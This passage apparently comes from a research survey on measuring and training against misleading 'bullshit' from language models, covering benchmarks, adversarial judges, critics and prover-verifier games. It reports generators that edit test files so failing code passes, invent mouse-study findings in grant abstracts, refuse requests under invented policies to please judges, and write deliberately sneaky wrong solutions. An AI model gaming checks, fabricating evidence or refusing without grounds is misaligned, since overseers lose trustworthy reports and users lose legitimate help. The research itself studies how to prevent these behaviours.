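The published correlations for these two models don't match their indices either. A correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini would give an index of 0.52, not 0.952. All six published pairs would agree if the correlations were ten times smaller, so a misplaced decimal point is the most likely explanation.

Other researchers have looked for stronger evidence of belief. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) checks whether a model also answers questions about related facts correctly. A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital but puts the country's parliament in Sydney has probably memorised a phrase. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks the model how defensible its answer is and, separately, how likely the answer is to be correct. This distinguishes commitment from belief, which matters when a model has been told to argue for something false, but it still relies on the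 model's own report.

*Telling FIBS* concedes that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something, and uses cases where the context makes this clear. If the prompt says that the oven has no quick-start button and the assistant says that it has one, the transcript alone shows that the assistant's claim is false. Relying on such cases is the most dependable of the three options for training. If the reward includes a measure of belief, a generator can raise its score by changing the beliefs it reports instead of its claims. Using lie detectors as a reward carries a similar risk. A developer could measure beliefs in a frozen copy of the starting model, but that copy would go out of date as the generator learnt new things.

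### Four kinds of misleading text

Since the index can't judge a single answer, Liang and colleagues also had a language model, o3-mini, label answers for four kinds of bullshit. They adapted the list from Bergstrom and Jevin West's book *Calling Bullshit*:

- **Empty rhetoric** is fluent and persuasive but has no substance, such as praise of a red car's "style, charm, and adventure".
- **Paltering** uses true statements to mislead. A salesperson might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out its high risks.
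- **Weasel words** avoid a definite claim, as in "studies suggest" that a product "may" help "in some cases".
- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions with nothing to back them up, like the one about the third microwave.

Paltering fits Frankfurt's definition badly. Choosing which truths to leave out requires close attention to the truth, so paltering is closer to lying. It was also the most harmful of the four kinds after training on human feedback. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind reduced the utility of evaluators' purchases, holding the others fixed. Before training, paltering reduced utility by 0.49 points and unverified claims by 0.58, a difference too small to be reliable. After training, the reductions were 0.89 and 0.53. A judge that detected only false claims would therefore have missed the most harmful kind of answer.

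Weasel words are a risky target because the labelling instructions single out qualifiers such as "might", "could" and "some", which honest writers also use when the evidence is uncertain. A generator penalised for using them could learn to sound certain even when the evidence is not. The penalty for unverified claims should discourage this, but only if the judge can tell which claims have support.

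The benchmark built around these labels, BullshitEval, has 2,400 scenarios. Each of 100 assistant roles, such as a car salesperson or financial adviser, appears in four contexts: the prompt describes the product's strengths, describes its weaknesses, leaves important features unspecified, or gives no details. In each context, users ask six kinds of question: requests for an overview, the main features or a recommendation, questions about a specific worry or a feature the prompt never mentions, and leading questions that invite agreement. Training on human feedback increased all four kinds of bullshit here too, but by only 8 to 10 percent, compared with 27 to 58 percent in the shopping scenarios. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering increased empty rhetoric by 20.9 percent and paltering by 11.5 percent.

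People hardly agreed on the labels. Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 participants and had ten of them rate each of 30 scenarios for each kind of bullshit. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The participants read only the users' questions and the assistant's answers, not the private product information, so they often could not tell what an answer had left out. This may explain part of the disagreement about paltering.

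The AI judge matched the raters' majority vote 70 to 90 percent of the time, and always did when at least 80 percent of the raters agreed. In a second study, 300 people read the judge's reasoning before deciding, and agreement with the judge was 89 to 96 percent. Liang and colleagues caution that the reasoning probably influenced their decisions. A developer who validates a judge this way may end up measuring how persuasive its explanations are.

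### Challenging a nonsensical question

BullshitBench avoids having to determine what a model believes. Its creator, Peter Gostev, wrote questions that use real professional vocabulary but make no sense. They have no correct answer, so any confident answer is bullshit. One legal question depends on the "Fiduciary Intensity" of a passage in a board resolution, a quantity that doesn't exist.

The second version has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, built with 13 techniques for producing nonsense. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judge each response. A response scores 2 (green) if it clearly pushes back, 1 (amber) if it partly recognizes the nonsense, and 0 (red) if it accepts the nonsense. According to Arena, the model-ranking company where Gostev works, the judges agree about 80 percent of the time.

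Scores rose quickly, but mostly for one developer. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time. Arena's overview, which covers models up to early 2026, gives these rates of clear pushback:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 91% |
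| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 12% | GPT-5.4: 48% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Pro: 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro: 37% |

Qwen 3.5, an open model from Alibaba, scored 78 percent, the best result outside Anthropic. Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored 13 percent. Arena concludes that developers can train this ability and shouldn't assume that a larger model will have it.

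Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on 8,000 of the benchmark's responses, argues that the scoring mixes the ability to detect bullshit with a habit of refusing. Asked about "Fiduciary Intensity", Gemini 2.0 Flash said that it wasn't a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave the response 0. Orbis searched the 3,242 red responses using text patterns and found explicit signs of detection in 194 of them, or 6 percent.

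Those responses are too few to account for the differences between developers. When Orbis moved them up to amber, OpenAI's average score rose from 0.769 to 0.782 and Anthropic's from 1.352 to 1.364. The low score for Gemini's answer also seems right for a bullshit detector, because a lawyer who noticed that a quantity was made up and then calculated it for the client would be bullshitting.

Orbis has a stronger case on length. Claude models averaged about 1,500 characters per response, while models with no known link to Claude averaged about 3,900, and the rubric marks a response down when the answer outweighs the objection. Letting a model reason first tended to make Claude's responses shorter and raise their scores, and to make other models' responses longer and lower their scores. Arena attributes this to training in reasoning, which it says teaches models to solve whatever problem they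 receive. That is compatible with Orbis's point about length. On one legal question, Gemini 3 Pro scored 2 without reasoning by rejecting the premise outright. With reasoning, it scored 0 for a longer response that dropped the objection, called the question magnificent and offered to synthesise an answer.

The bigger problem for a developer is that every question in the benchmark is nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get full marks. This matters little when testing existing models, because a model that refused every request would soon lose its users. But using the benchmark as a reward would be dangerous, since generators have already learnt to get high scores from a judge by refusing requests under invented policies. A training set would also need sensible questions that sound just as strange, with a penalty for objecting to them.

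The GPT judge also favored OpenAI's models, scoring them 0.26 points higher on the two-point scale than the other two judges did. Agreement among the three judges (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.664, far higher than the figures for people labelling BullshitEval, but the tasks differ, and the models may agree because they share the same biases.

### Where the labels can come from

An answer key supports the first target, false claims, and it can support others if the developer controls what the generator sees. In the shopping scenarios, if the generator's prompt says that the oven has no quick-start button and the generator claims it has one, the claim is a knowing falsehood. If the prompt doesn't mention the button, a confident answer either way is unfounded, even if it turns out to be true. Leaving the fact out gives the closest thing to a direct label for bullshit, because the developer knows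 that the generator had no basis for its claim. This works best for facts the generator couldn't have learnt in earlier training, such as the features of a made-up product.

Experts are the natural source of labels for paltering and empty rhetoric, where each statement may be true and the fault lies in the overall impression. The experts need to see the information the generator had. Keeping only the cases where most of them agree gives cleaner labels but also removes the subtle cases, which a generator trained against the judge is likely to find.

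Planted errors are easier to label, because whoever writes a nonsensical question or inserts a false sentence into a sound text knows exactly where the fault is. They can also keep the original as a matching example without the fault. But planted faults may not resemble the ones a generator produces by itself. Asking a model to bullshit is not a reliable way to make examples either. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with instructions to tell the truth, lie or bullshit. All three chose the correct answer at least 99.9 percent of the time when told to be truthful, but they behaved very differently from one another when told to bullshit. A judge trained on one model's bullshit might therefore miss another's.

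Reference texts need no marking, because the developer already knows which texts came from the references and which from the generator. These labels therefore take the least work to produce and to renew as the generator changes. But they record only where a text came from, so they directly support only the fourth target, text that looks machine-written.

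## Training a generator to pass for reference texts

A generator can learn to sound like its reference texts and still bullshit, but training it to pass for them might also make its answers more correct. A discriminator may start by recognising generated answers from their length or frequently used phrases. Once the generator has matched the references on those, the discriminator can improve only by detecting less obvious differences. If every reference is correct, these could include errors in the generated answers. Bou and colleagues tested whether this happens with current language models, using a method they call Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL).

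### Why text GANs need reinforcement learning

Discrete tokens block the derivatives that an image generator learns from, so a text GAN has to adjust the probabilities of words instead of the words themselves.

Suppose that a generator writes "may" with probability $p = 0.3$ and "will" otherwise, and that the discriminator scores the sentence 0.8 with "may" and 0.4 with "will". The expected score is $0.4 + 0.4p$, which rises smoothly with $p$ at a slope of 0.4. The policy gradient, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, estimates such slopes from samples:

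$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[D(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[D(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, or just $p$ in the example. Each "may" contributes 0.8/0.3, about 2.67, and each "will" contributes −0.4/0.7, about −0.57. Weighted by how often the generator writes each word, these contributions average 0.4. The discriminator only has to supply a score, not a derivative. The estimate is noisy, because single samples are far from the average and a text of several hundred tokens gets only one score.

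*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) credits this step to SeqGAN, a text GAN from 2017. The early systems disappointed many researchers, and one later paper was titled *Language GANs Falling Short*. TextGAIL, from 2021, had much the same structure as RAL, but its developers measured the quality and variety of its text, not whether it could learn to give exact answers. They also trained the generator directly on the reference texts. Doing that with a current reasoning model would require collecting experts' reasoning as well as their answers.

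### One round of training

RAL needs only prompts with reference answers. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts. The generator reasons about each one and writes several answers, usually eight.
2. Discard the reasoning. Give any answer in the wrong format a reward of 0 and keep it out of the judge's training, so that stray reasoning can't reveal which answers are generated.
3. Have the judge give each remaining answer its one-token verdict, A for reference or B for generated, and reward the generator with the probability of A.
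4. Update the generator with GRPO and a KL penalty.
5. Train the judge to reply B to these answers and A to their references, unless it is already too accurate.

The probability carries more information than the verdict. If the judge assigns A probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 for three answers, its verdict is B each time, but the third answer gets the highest reward. Damani and colleagues explain that the plain probability is also a safer reward than its log-odds, which have no lower limit. An answer with a probability of 0.001 would score −6.9 in log-odds, and a few such answers could dominate an update.

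### Keeping the judge useful

The exception in step 5 is there because the judge can become so accurate that its scores no longer help the generator improve. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 produce the same update as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If the judge has found one giveaway that all the generator's answers share, the remaining differences in score may be little more than noise, which the rescaling amplifies. Bou and colleagues therefore track a running average of the judge's accuracy and skip the judge's updates while that average is above 90 percent for multiplication or 75 percent for their other tasks. After 20 or 50 skips in a row, depending on the task, they train the judge anyway.

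A judge trained alongside the generator can also lose its ability to detect the generator's earlier tricks. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports this for RARO, a method in which one model acts as both generator and judge. RARO normally draws half of the judge's examples from a replay buffer, a store of the generator's past answers. Without the buffer, the generator cycled through tricks that the judge had stopped recognising. The judge's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the judge called every comparison a tie. On DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a generator with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35.4 percent accuracy without the buffer and 41.3 percent with it. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the expert answers gave 35.7 percent.

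*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes how bullshit could return if the judge trains only on the generator's newest answers. If the generator switches from inventing answers to refusing to answer, the judge's new examples are all refusals. The judge then gradually loses its ability to recognise invented answers, and the generator can start producing them again. To prevent this, the paper's method draws half of each judge batch from the last 4,096 comparisons, or about 16 training steps, while the generator still learns only from its newest answers.

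They tested the remedy on generative adversarial distillation (GAD). *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAD to make a small model pass for a stronger one. The remedy added 1.0 to 2.0 points on a scale where 50 means parity with a reference answer. In one run, the judge's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. The gains are small, but they appeared with two generators and three evaluating models.

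For their hardest task, writing grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues used a buffer covering the last 500 steps and a second copy of the judge. The first copy trains, while the second sets the rewards and moves 0.5 percent of the way towards the first after each update. A sudden change in the first copy therefore takes about 140 updates to have half its effect on the rewards, so the generator's target shifts gradually. RARO's buffer, by contrast, keeps everything. It is still unclear how much history is best to keep, since the three teams worked on different tasks.

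### When every reference is correct

Bou and colleagues first used tasks that have an answer checker, but left the checker out of RAL's training. In the first, a 0.6-billion-parameter generator multiplies four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, a 1.7-billion-parameter generator combines three or four numbers into an expression that reaches a target, and writes it into a Python file. In the third, an 8-billion-parameter generator works out a molecule's chemical formula from a line of text encoding its structure.

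| Training signal | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Answer checker times judge's score | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the references | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| RAL, judge the same size as the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, larger judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

These results support the idea that the judge eventually runs out of shallow differences between generated and reference texts. Nobody told the judge which of the generator's answers were wrong, yet its scores became good enough to train a generator to multiply. A 4-billion-parameter judge was enough for multiplication, while the best results on the other two tasks came from a 32-billion-parameter judge.

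The evidence that RAL beats an answer checker is weaker. On multiplication and Countdown-Code, their 95 percent confidence intervals overlap. RAL also trained for longer than the runs with an answer checker, and each method's figure comes from its best checkpoint on the evaluation set, so RAL had more chances at a high score. The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, which include 0.2 for each well-formed submission that fails. If every submission was well formed, rewards of 0.878 and 0.858 correspond to success rates of about 85 and 82 percent.

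The judge's prompts also helped it on two tasks. The multiplication prompt described the references as exact products, and the Countdown-Code prompt listed the rules for a valid solution. The chemistry prompt contained only the problem, but RAL had its clearest lead over the answer checker on that task. A likely reason is that a right-or-wrong reward gives no training signal when all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, whereas a judge can still score a nearly correct answer above one that is far off.

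But supervised fine-tuning scored 0.945 on chemistry, far above the other methods. It is also the simplest method in the table, since it just trains the generator to reproduce the reference answers, so a developer should try it before building an adversarial loop. It failed at multiplication, where the generator had to produce the product without working it out first.

### The oyster abstracts

The next task has no right answers. Bou and colleagues asked a generator for a plausible research abstract without naming a field, and used 5,000 biomedical abstracts as references. They compared a co-trained judge with a frozen one, Claude Haiku 4.5. The frozen judge saw each generated abstract next to a real one and had to pick the real one. Its prompt also specified that the real abstracts were biomedical.

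The generator's reward from the frozen judge kept rising, but by the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic in ecotoxicology rather than the intended field. Bou and colleagues reproduce two of these abstracts in full, both of which earned the maximum reward. Each describes an invented experiment with 28 days of exposure, pages of measurements and significance tests, and a mean shell length of 57.2 millimetres.

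With the co-trained judge, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell at first but then recovered. The formula for the optimal discriminator explains why this judge resists such a collapse. When most generated abstracts are about oysters and hardly any reference abstracts are, the topic alone is enough to identify an abstract as generated. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, though, because the two judges were different models and the frozen one gave only rewards of 0 or 1.

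The co-trained judge fixed the repetition, and its generator's abstracts covered a suitable range of topics. But the abstracts were still made up, because this generator had no experiments to report either.

### Grant abstracts and invented findings

Bou and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter generator to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It received only a proposal's title and an instruction to write something plausible and credible to specialists. The references were about 20,000 real abstracts from the 2026 fiscal year.

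In the test, an evaluator saw a title with one real and one generated abstract and had to say which was generated. The fooling rate is the share of comparisons in which the evaluator mistook the real abstract for the generated one, so 50 percent means the evaluator did no better than chance. The human evaluators all had or were working towards a doctorate in a biomedical field.

| Writer of the generated abstract | Fooling rate, human experts | Fooling rate, five model judges |
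|---|---|---|
| Generator after RAL | 55% | 35% |
| Same generator before RAL | 44% | at most 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The experts could not tell the trained generator's abstracts from real ones. It fooled them 55 percent of the time, with a margin of error of 9 points, but it had already fooled them 44 percent of the time before training, so it is less certain how much the training contributed. Training had a far larger effect on the model judges, although they still picked out the generated abstract about two times in three.

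The content of the generated abstracts is more troubling than the rates. Bou and colleagues observed that later abstracts had more coherent arguments, with hypotheses based on purported preliminary findings. For a title proposing a nanomedicine for acute kidney injury, the generator wrote that the team's nanomedicine had already worked in mice and had done better than bardoxolone methyl, a drug in clinical development. Nothing in the generator's input supported these claims. The real abstract also described promising results in mice, but for a different treatment, a nanoparticle made from tellurium and caffeic acid. All five model judges and most of the experts mistook the real abstract for the generated one.

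The reward favours such inventions because real applicants often have preliminary results. Suppose that 70 percent of real abstracts report some and only 20 percent of generated ones do. A discriminator that used only this difference would give an abstract with preliminary results a probability of 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78, of being real, and one without them 0.30/1.10, or about 0.27. Claiming a mouse study would raise the generator's reward by about 0.5 whether or not the study took place, because the discriminator has only a title and an abstract and can't check.

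This is bullshit under the definition based on how a text is produced, because the training rewarded claims for being convincing, regardless of their accuracy. The prompt asked for a plausible abstract, so nobody was misled about a real proposal, but the training would have been the same if someone had meant to submit the results. It made the text more specific and better argued, and readers often take those qualities as signs of honest work.

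Bou and colleagues suggest giving the generator real results to write about and showing them to the judge as well. A careful judge could then learn to tell a generated abstract from a real one when it invents a mouse study, and penalise it. The generator would still learn whatever exaggerations real applicants use, because the references contain them.

### What other designs require

Several related methods use the same game with different supervision. GAD takes its references from a stronger model, and RARO takes them from experts. VARL (Damani et al.) adds an answer checker. In *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), the generator writes only the reasoning for an answer that another model has already given.

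| Method | What the developer supplies | What discourages invention |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | Reference answers | Whatever the judge can infer from the references |
| GAD | A stronger model's answers to the same prompts | Comparison with the stronger model's answer, errors included |
| RARO | Expert answers | Comparison with the expert's answer |
| TraceForge | Reasoning from the family of models it imitates, with the prompts and answers | Nothing beyond the need to look genuine |
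| VARL | Reference answers and an answer checker | The answer checker, for whatever it can check |

In GAD, the judge compares the generator's answer with a stronger model's answer to the same prompt, and the generator's reward is the score for its own answer. Chi and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the stronger model. On everyday chat prompts, GPT-4o gave their best generator, which has 14 billion parameters, a score of 52.1 and GPT-5-Chat 51.7. The generator's answers were a third longer, averaging 439 tokens against 329, so GPT-4o may partly have rewarded length. When Ma and colleagues ran GAD again, it beat plain fine-tuning by 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the generator and the evaluating model.

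RARO's judge also compares two answers, but it may declare a tie. On mathematics, the judge's reward is 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake, so it should declare a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55 percent. The generator gets a reward of 0.6 for a tie, so it makes progress even when its answers can't pass for the expert's. After about 150 training steps, roughly 70 percent of verdicts were ties.

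Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, clearly beat fine-tuning but did not match training with an answer checker. On a number puzzle like Countdown-Code, RARO reached 54.4 percent, compared with 57.7 percent for the answer checker and 40.7 percent for fine-tuning. On DeepMath, with a larger generator, RARO reached 57.5 percent, the answer checker 66.2 percent and fine-tuning 42.3 percent. In poetry, which has no answer checker, GPT-5 preferred the RARO generator's poem to the published one 25 percent of the time, compared with 5.9 percent for fine-tuning.

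TraceForge goes furthest towards rewarding appearance alone. Its generator receives a question and a finished answer and writes reasoning that leads from one to the other, in the style of the Qwen family of models. An outside judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, estimated the probability that each piece of reasoning was genuine. Its estimates averaged 0.66 for real Qwen reasoning, 0.68 for generated reasoning after five rounds of adversarial training, and 0.82 when TraceForge's own judge picked the best of four attempts. The selected fakes scored well above the real reasoning, which shows that the outside judge was responding to something other than whether the reasoning was genuine.

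The invented reasoning may still be useful. Wang fine-tuned one model on Claude Fable 5's answers with their own reasoning, and another on the same answers with TraceForge's reasoning. The second model scored 3.7 and 7.1 points higher on two coding tests. But leads of a few points are weak evidence, because each result comes from a single run, and the first model's score on one of those tests fell from 66 to 34 percent during training before returning to 65.

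### Letting the judge count only after a check

VARL multiplies the two rewards. If $c$ is 1 when an answer passes the answer checker and 0 when it fails, and $D$ is the judge's probability that the answer is a reference, the generator earns

$$R = c \cdot D$$

A wrong answer gets no reward even if it looks perfectly human, while a correct but clumsy answer with $D = 0.2$ gets a reward of 0.2. The judge can therefore influence how the generator writes a correct answer, but can't reward it for a wrong one.

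On a set of faulty programs, VARL raised the share the generator repaired from 50 to 65 percent while keeping its edits about as small as a human programmer's. Training with only the answer checker also improved accuracy, but the generator tended to rewrite whole programs. Training with only the judge kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

Multiplying the two rewards also protects against a flawed answer checker. In Countdown-Code, the generator can edit the test file so that any submission passes. After fine-tuning, generators trained on the answer checker alone did this more than 96 percent of the time, while VARL's did it 1 percent of the time, even though a tenth of its references contained the same cheat. Adding the rewards worked much worse. A cheat that passes the test with $D = 0.05$ earns 0.05 if the rewards are multiplied but 1.05 if they are added, which is more than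 an honest failure could earn.

The remedy depends on the quality of the check. For their story-writing task, Damani and colleagues used another language model's preference in place of an answer checker, so both parts of the reward were model judgments. A judge that read whole stories relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. Giving the judge short descriptions of plot, style and tone made training steadier. For grant abstracts, a developer could check that every reported result appears in the applicant's data, but a check of only format or topic would miss the invented mice.

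### Does the judge have to be as large as the generator?

Wang first assumed a smaller model could judge a larger one, but reports that this failed. Within a few hundred steps, the judge had learnt shortcuts that separated real from generated reasoning but gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang doesn't give the sizes of the two models or any measurements of the failure.

Bou and colleagues found that larger judges did better on all three tasks that had an answer checker, but none of their judges was smaller than its generator. Chi and colleagues found no benefit from a larger judge. For a 3-billion-parameter generator, replacing a judge of the same size with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8. For a 7-billion-parameter generator, a 14-billion-parameter judge lowered it from 50.8 to 50.5.

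The tasks may explain much of this disagreement. Bou and colleagues' judge has to decide in a single token, without working out the answer, whether an eight-digit product is wrong, and larger models are better at that. Ordinary chat answers differ from a stronger model's partly in style, which a judge of any size can learn to recognise. A larger judge may then become too good for the generator to keep up with, and GAD has no rule for skipping the judge's updates.

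A small judge might be able to train a larger generator if it reasons before each verdict, but none of these experiments tested this. RARO's judge does reason first, and when Cai and colleagues removed that step, it output a tie for every comparison. The question matters most to developers of the largest models, who have no larger model to use as a judge.

A larger judge would not have helped with the grant abstracts, because no judge could have told from a title and an abstract whether the mouse study had taken place. The judge already had 235 billion parameters, seven times as many as the generator, although it uses only 22 billion of them for any one token.

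## Training against a critic whose objections can be checked

A judge that sees only a title and an abstract can't know whether a mouse study took place, but anyone with the laboratory's records could find out. Some training methods use outside information of this kind, such as an encyclopedia, a test program or an answer key, to check a model's specific objections or answers.

### Disputing one fact at a time

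In *RLAC*'s biography task, a text deserves full marks only if every claim in it is true. Let $R(y,c)$ be 1 if claim $c$ in biography $y$ is true and 0 if it is false. The generator should then maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{c} R(y,c)\right]$$

because a single false claim brings the minimum down to 0. Finding the minimum would mean looking up every claim. The critic replaces that search with a guess about which claim is most likely to fail. One round of training goes as follows:

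1. The generator writes ten biographies of the same person, each four or eight sentences long.
2. The critic, working from its own knowledge, makes four attempts to find a false claim in each biography. Each time it gives a reason, a sentence number and the disputed claim in at most eight words.
3. The validator checks that the sentence really makes this claim, and then looks the claim up in Wikipedia.
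4. Training makes the generator more likely to write biographies whose disputed claims were true, and the critic more likely to name claims that turn out to be false.

The first check in step 3 stops the critic from winning by attributing an error to the generator that it never made.

The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies of 50 people who were not in the training set. Both the generator and the critic started from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

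| Training | True facts per biography | False facts | Share true | Checks used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| Checking every fact (FactTune-FS) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC's reduction in checks is a stronger result than its lead in accuracy. It used 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS here and 4.4 times fewer for four-sentence biographies, so the reduction grows with the length of the text. The lead in accuracy is small, and FactScore served as both validator and test, so the test would not reveal a false claim that the generator had learnt to get past it.

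Even a weak critic gives a useful reward. If a biography has 24 true claims and 3 false ones, a critic that picks claims at random will pick a true one 24 times out of 27, so the generator's average reward is 0.89, the share of its claims that are true. A perfect critic would always pick a false claim, and the generator would get no reward. As the critic improves, mostly true biographies get less reward, until only entirely true ones are rewarded.

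*RLAC* also tested a frozen critic, using a smaller generator that started with 19.6 true and 12.1 false facts per biography. The generator ended with 17.8 true and 3.8 false facts against the frozen critic, and 21.6 true and 4.8 false against a co-trained one. The share of true facts was nearly the same (0.825 and 0.817), but the generator trained against the frozen critic reached it partly by making fewer claims. *RLAC* treats this as evasion, but it could also be what an honest writer does when unsure, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. The frozen critic did get worse at identifying false claims, though. Soon about 81 percent of the claims it disputed were true, compared with about 60 percent for the co-trained critic after 16 rounds.

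The validator matters more than either choice of critic. When random labels replaced its verdicts, the share of true facts fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619.

Programs have too many possible inputs to check them all, so the critic writes one input that it predicts will break the program. The validator runs that input through the program and a reference solution, then compares the outputs. RLAC ran 192,000 tests in training, while a method that used all the supplied tests ran 7.86 million. RLAC averaged 56.6 across several coding benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for that method.

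### Explanations that a weaker model can check

In a prover-verifier game, the generator has to supply evidence that a weaker model can check. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the idea with small networks. In one example, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the generator is trained to make it answer yes. The generator learns to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learns to check that location. If there is no plus, the generator sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

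Such a verifier is *complete* if some generator can always convince it when the right answer is yes. It is *sound* if no generator can make it answer yes when the right answer is no. Soundness is the property that matters for bullshit, and it is much harder to test because it must hold against every generator anyone might train.

Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to language models and school mathematics. A single generator plays both the helpful and the sneaky role, depending on its prompt. The verifier trains on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, and learns to score the correct one higher. The generator then trains against that verifier. In the next round, a fresh verifier trains on solutions from all earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones that fooled the previous verifier, and the generator restarts from its original weights. The generator and verifier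 train on different problems.

The reward that worked best in practice departs from the theoretical rule that the helpful role always earns more for a correct solution. It subtracts the average verifier score for the batch and gives a flat −1 to anything at or below average. Suppose that four solutions to one problem have verifier scores of 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, with an average of 1:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Helpful role earns | Sneaky role earns |
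|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Incorrect | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Incorrect | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the helpful role, an unconvincing correct solution receives less reward than a mildly convincing incorrect one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that follows the theory, but the solutions from the two roles soon differed so much in style that even a very small model could tell them apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learnt to recognise the sneaky style instead of the errors.

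### What checkability cost in 2024

For OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues used a generator and a verifier from the GPT-4 family. The verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the generator's computing power. They first trained a generator only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. The paper reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

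The game kept the solutions readable but gave up about half of the gain in accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports about 60 percent accuracy for the game and 80 percent for training on correctness alone.

Seventy-five contractors tested readability by judging whether each solution was correct within 45 seconds. Over successive rounds, they judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did as well on these as on the starting model's solutions, although the generator now solved many more problems. The verifier was therefore a reasonable substitute for hurried people, at least on short arithmetic problems.

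The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In round 1, the sneaky generator multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In round 3, its arithmetic was right, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, so it gave her father's age as 75 instead of 45. A reader has to check the solution against the question to catch that error.

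The evidence for this decline is weaker than the evidence on helpful solutions. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Learning or fatigue may have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the generator's computing power, training became unstable and produced nonsense. A verifier as large as the generator didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, possibly because a sneaky generator of equal ability can predict its mistakes. Between these sizes, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, no attack fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the generator's computing power within 8,000 training steps, while some attacks still fooled a verifier with a thousandth until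 the fifth round.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee avoid the trade-off by splitting the generator into a solver and a translator. They train the solver only for correct answers, then freeze it. The translator rewrites the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the same answer. To train the verifier, a sneaky translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers. It is given the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

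With Llama-2-7b-chat as both solver and translator, the solver reached 57.0 percent accuracy on school mathematics and the translated solutions reached 56.9 percent. An ordinary prover-verifier game with the same models reached only 22.3 percent. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the generator in the ordinary game couldn't reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have been a main cause of its low score. They also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

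The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so about 43 percent of the translations argue for a wrong answer. In the theoretical game, the translator gets a higher reward for making those convincing too. The experiment's reward weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. When the solver is wrong, a translation that the verifier scores above average gets a penalty equal to its relative score, while one scored below average loses a flat 2 points. With four versions per problem, the relative score can't exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than an unconvincing one. Only a verifier that reliably rejects wrong answers protects the reader from these translations.

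### What the theory can promise

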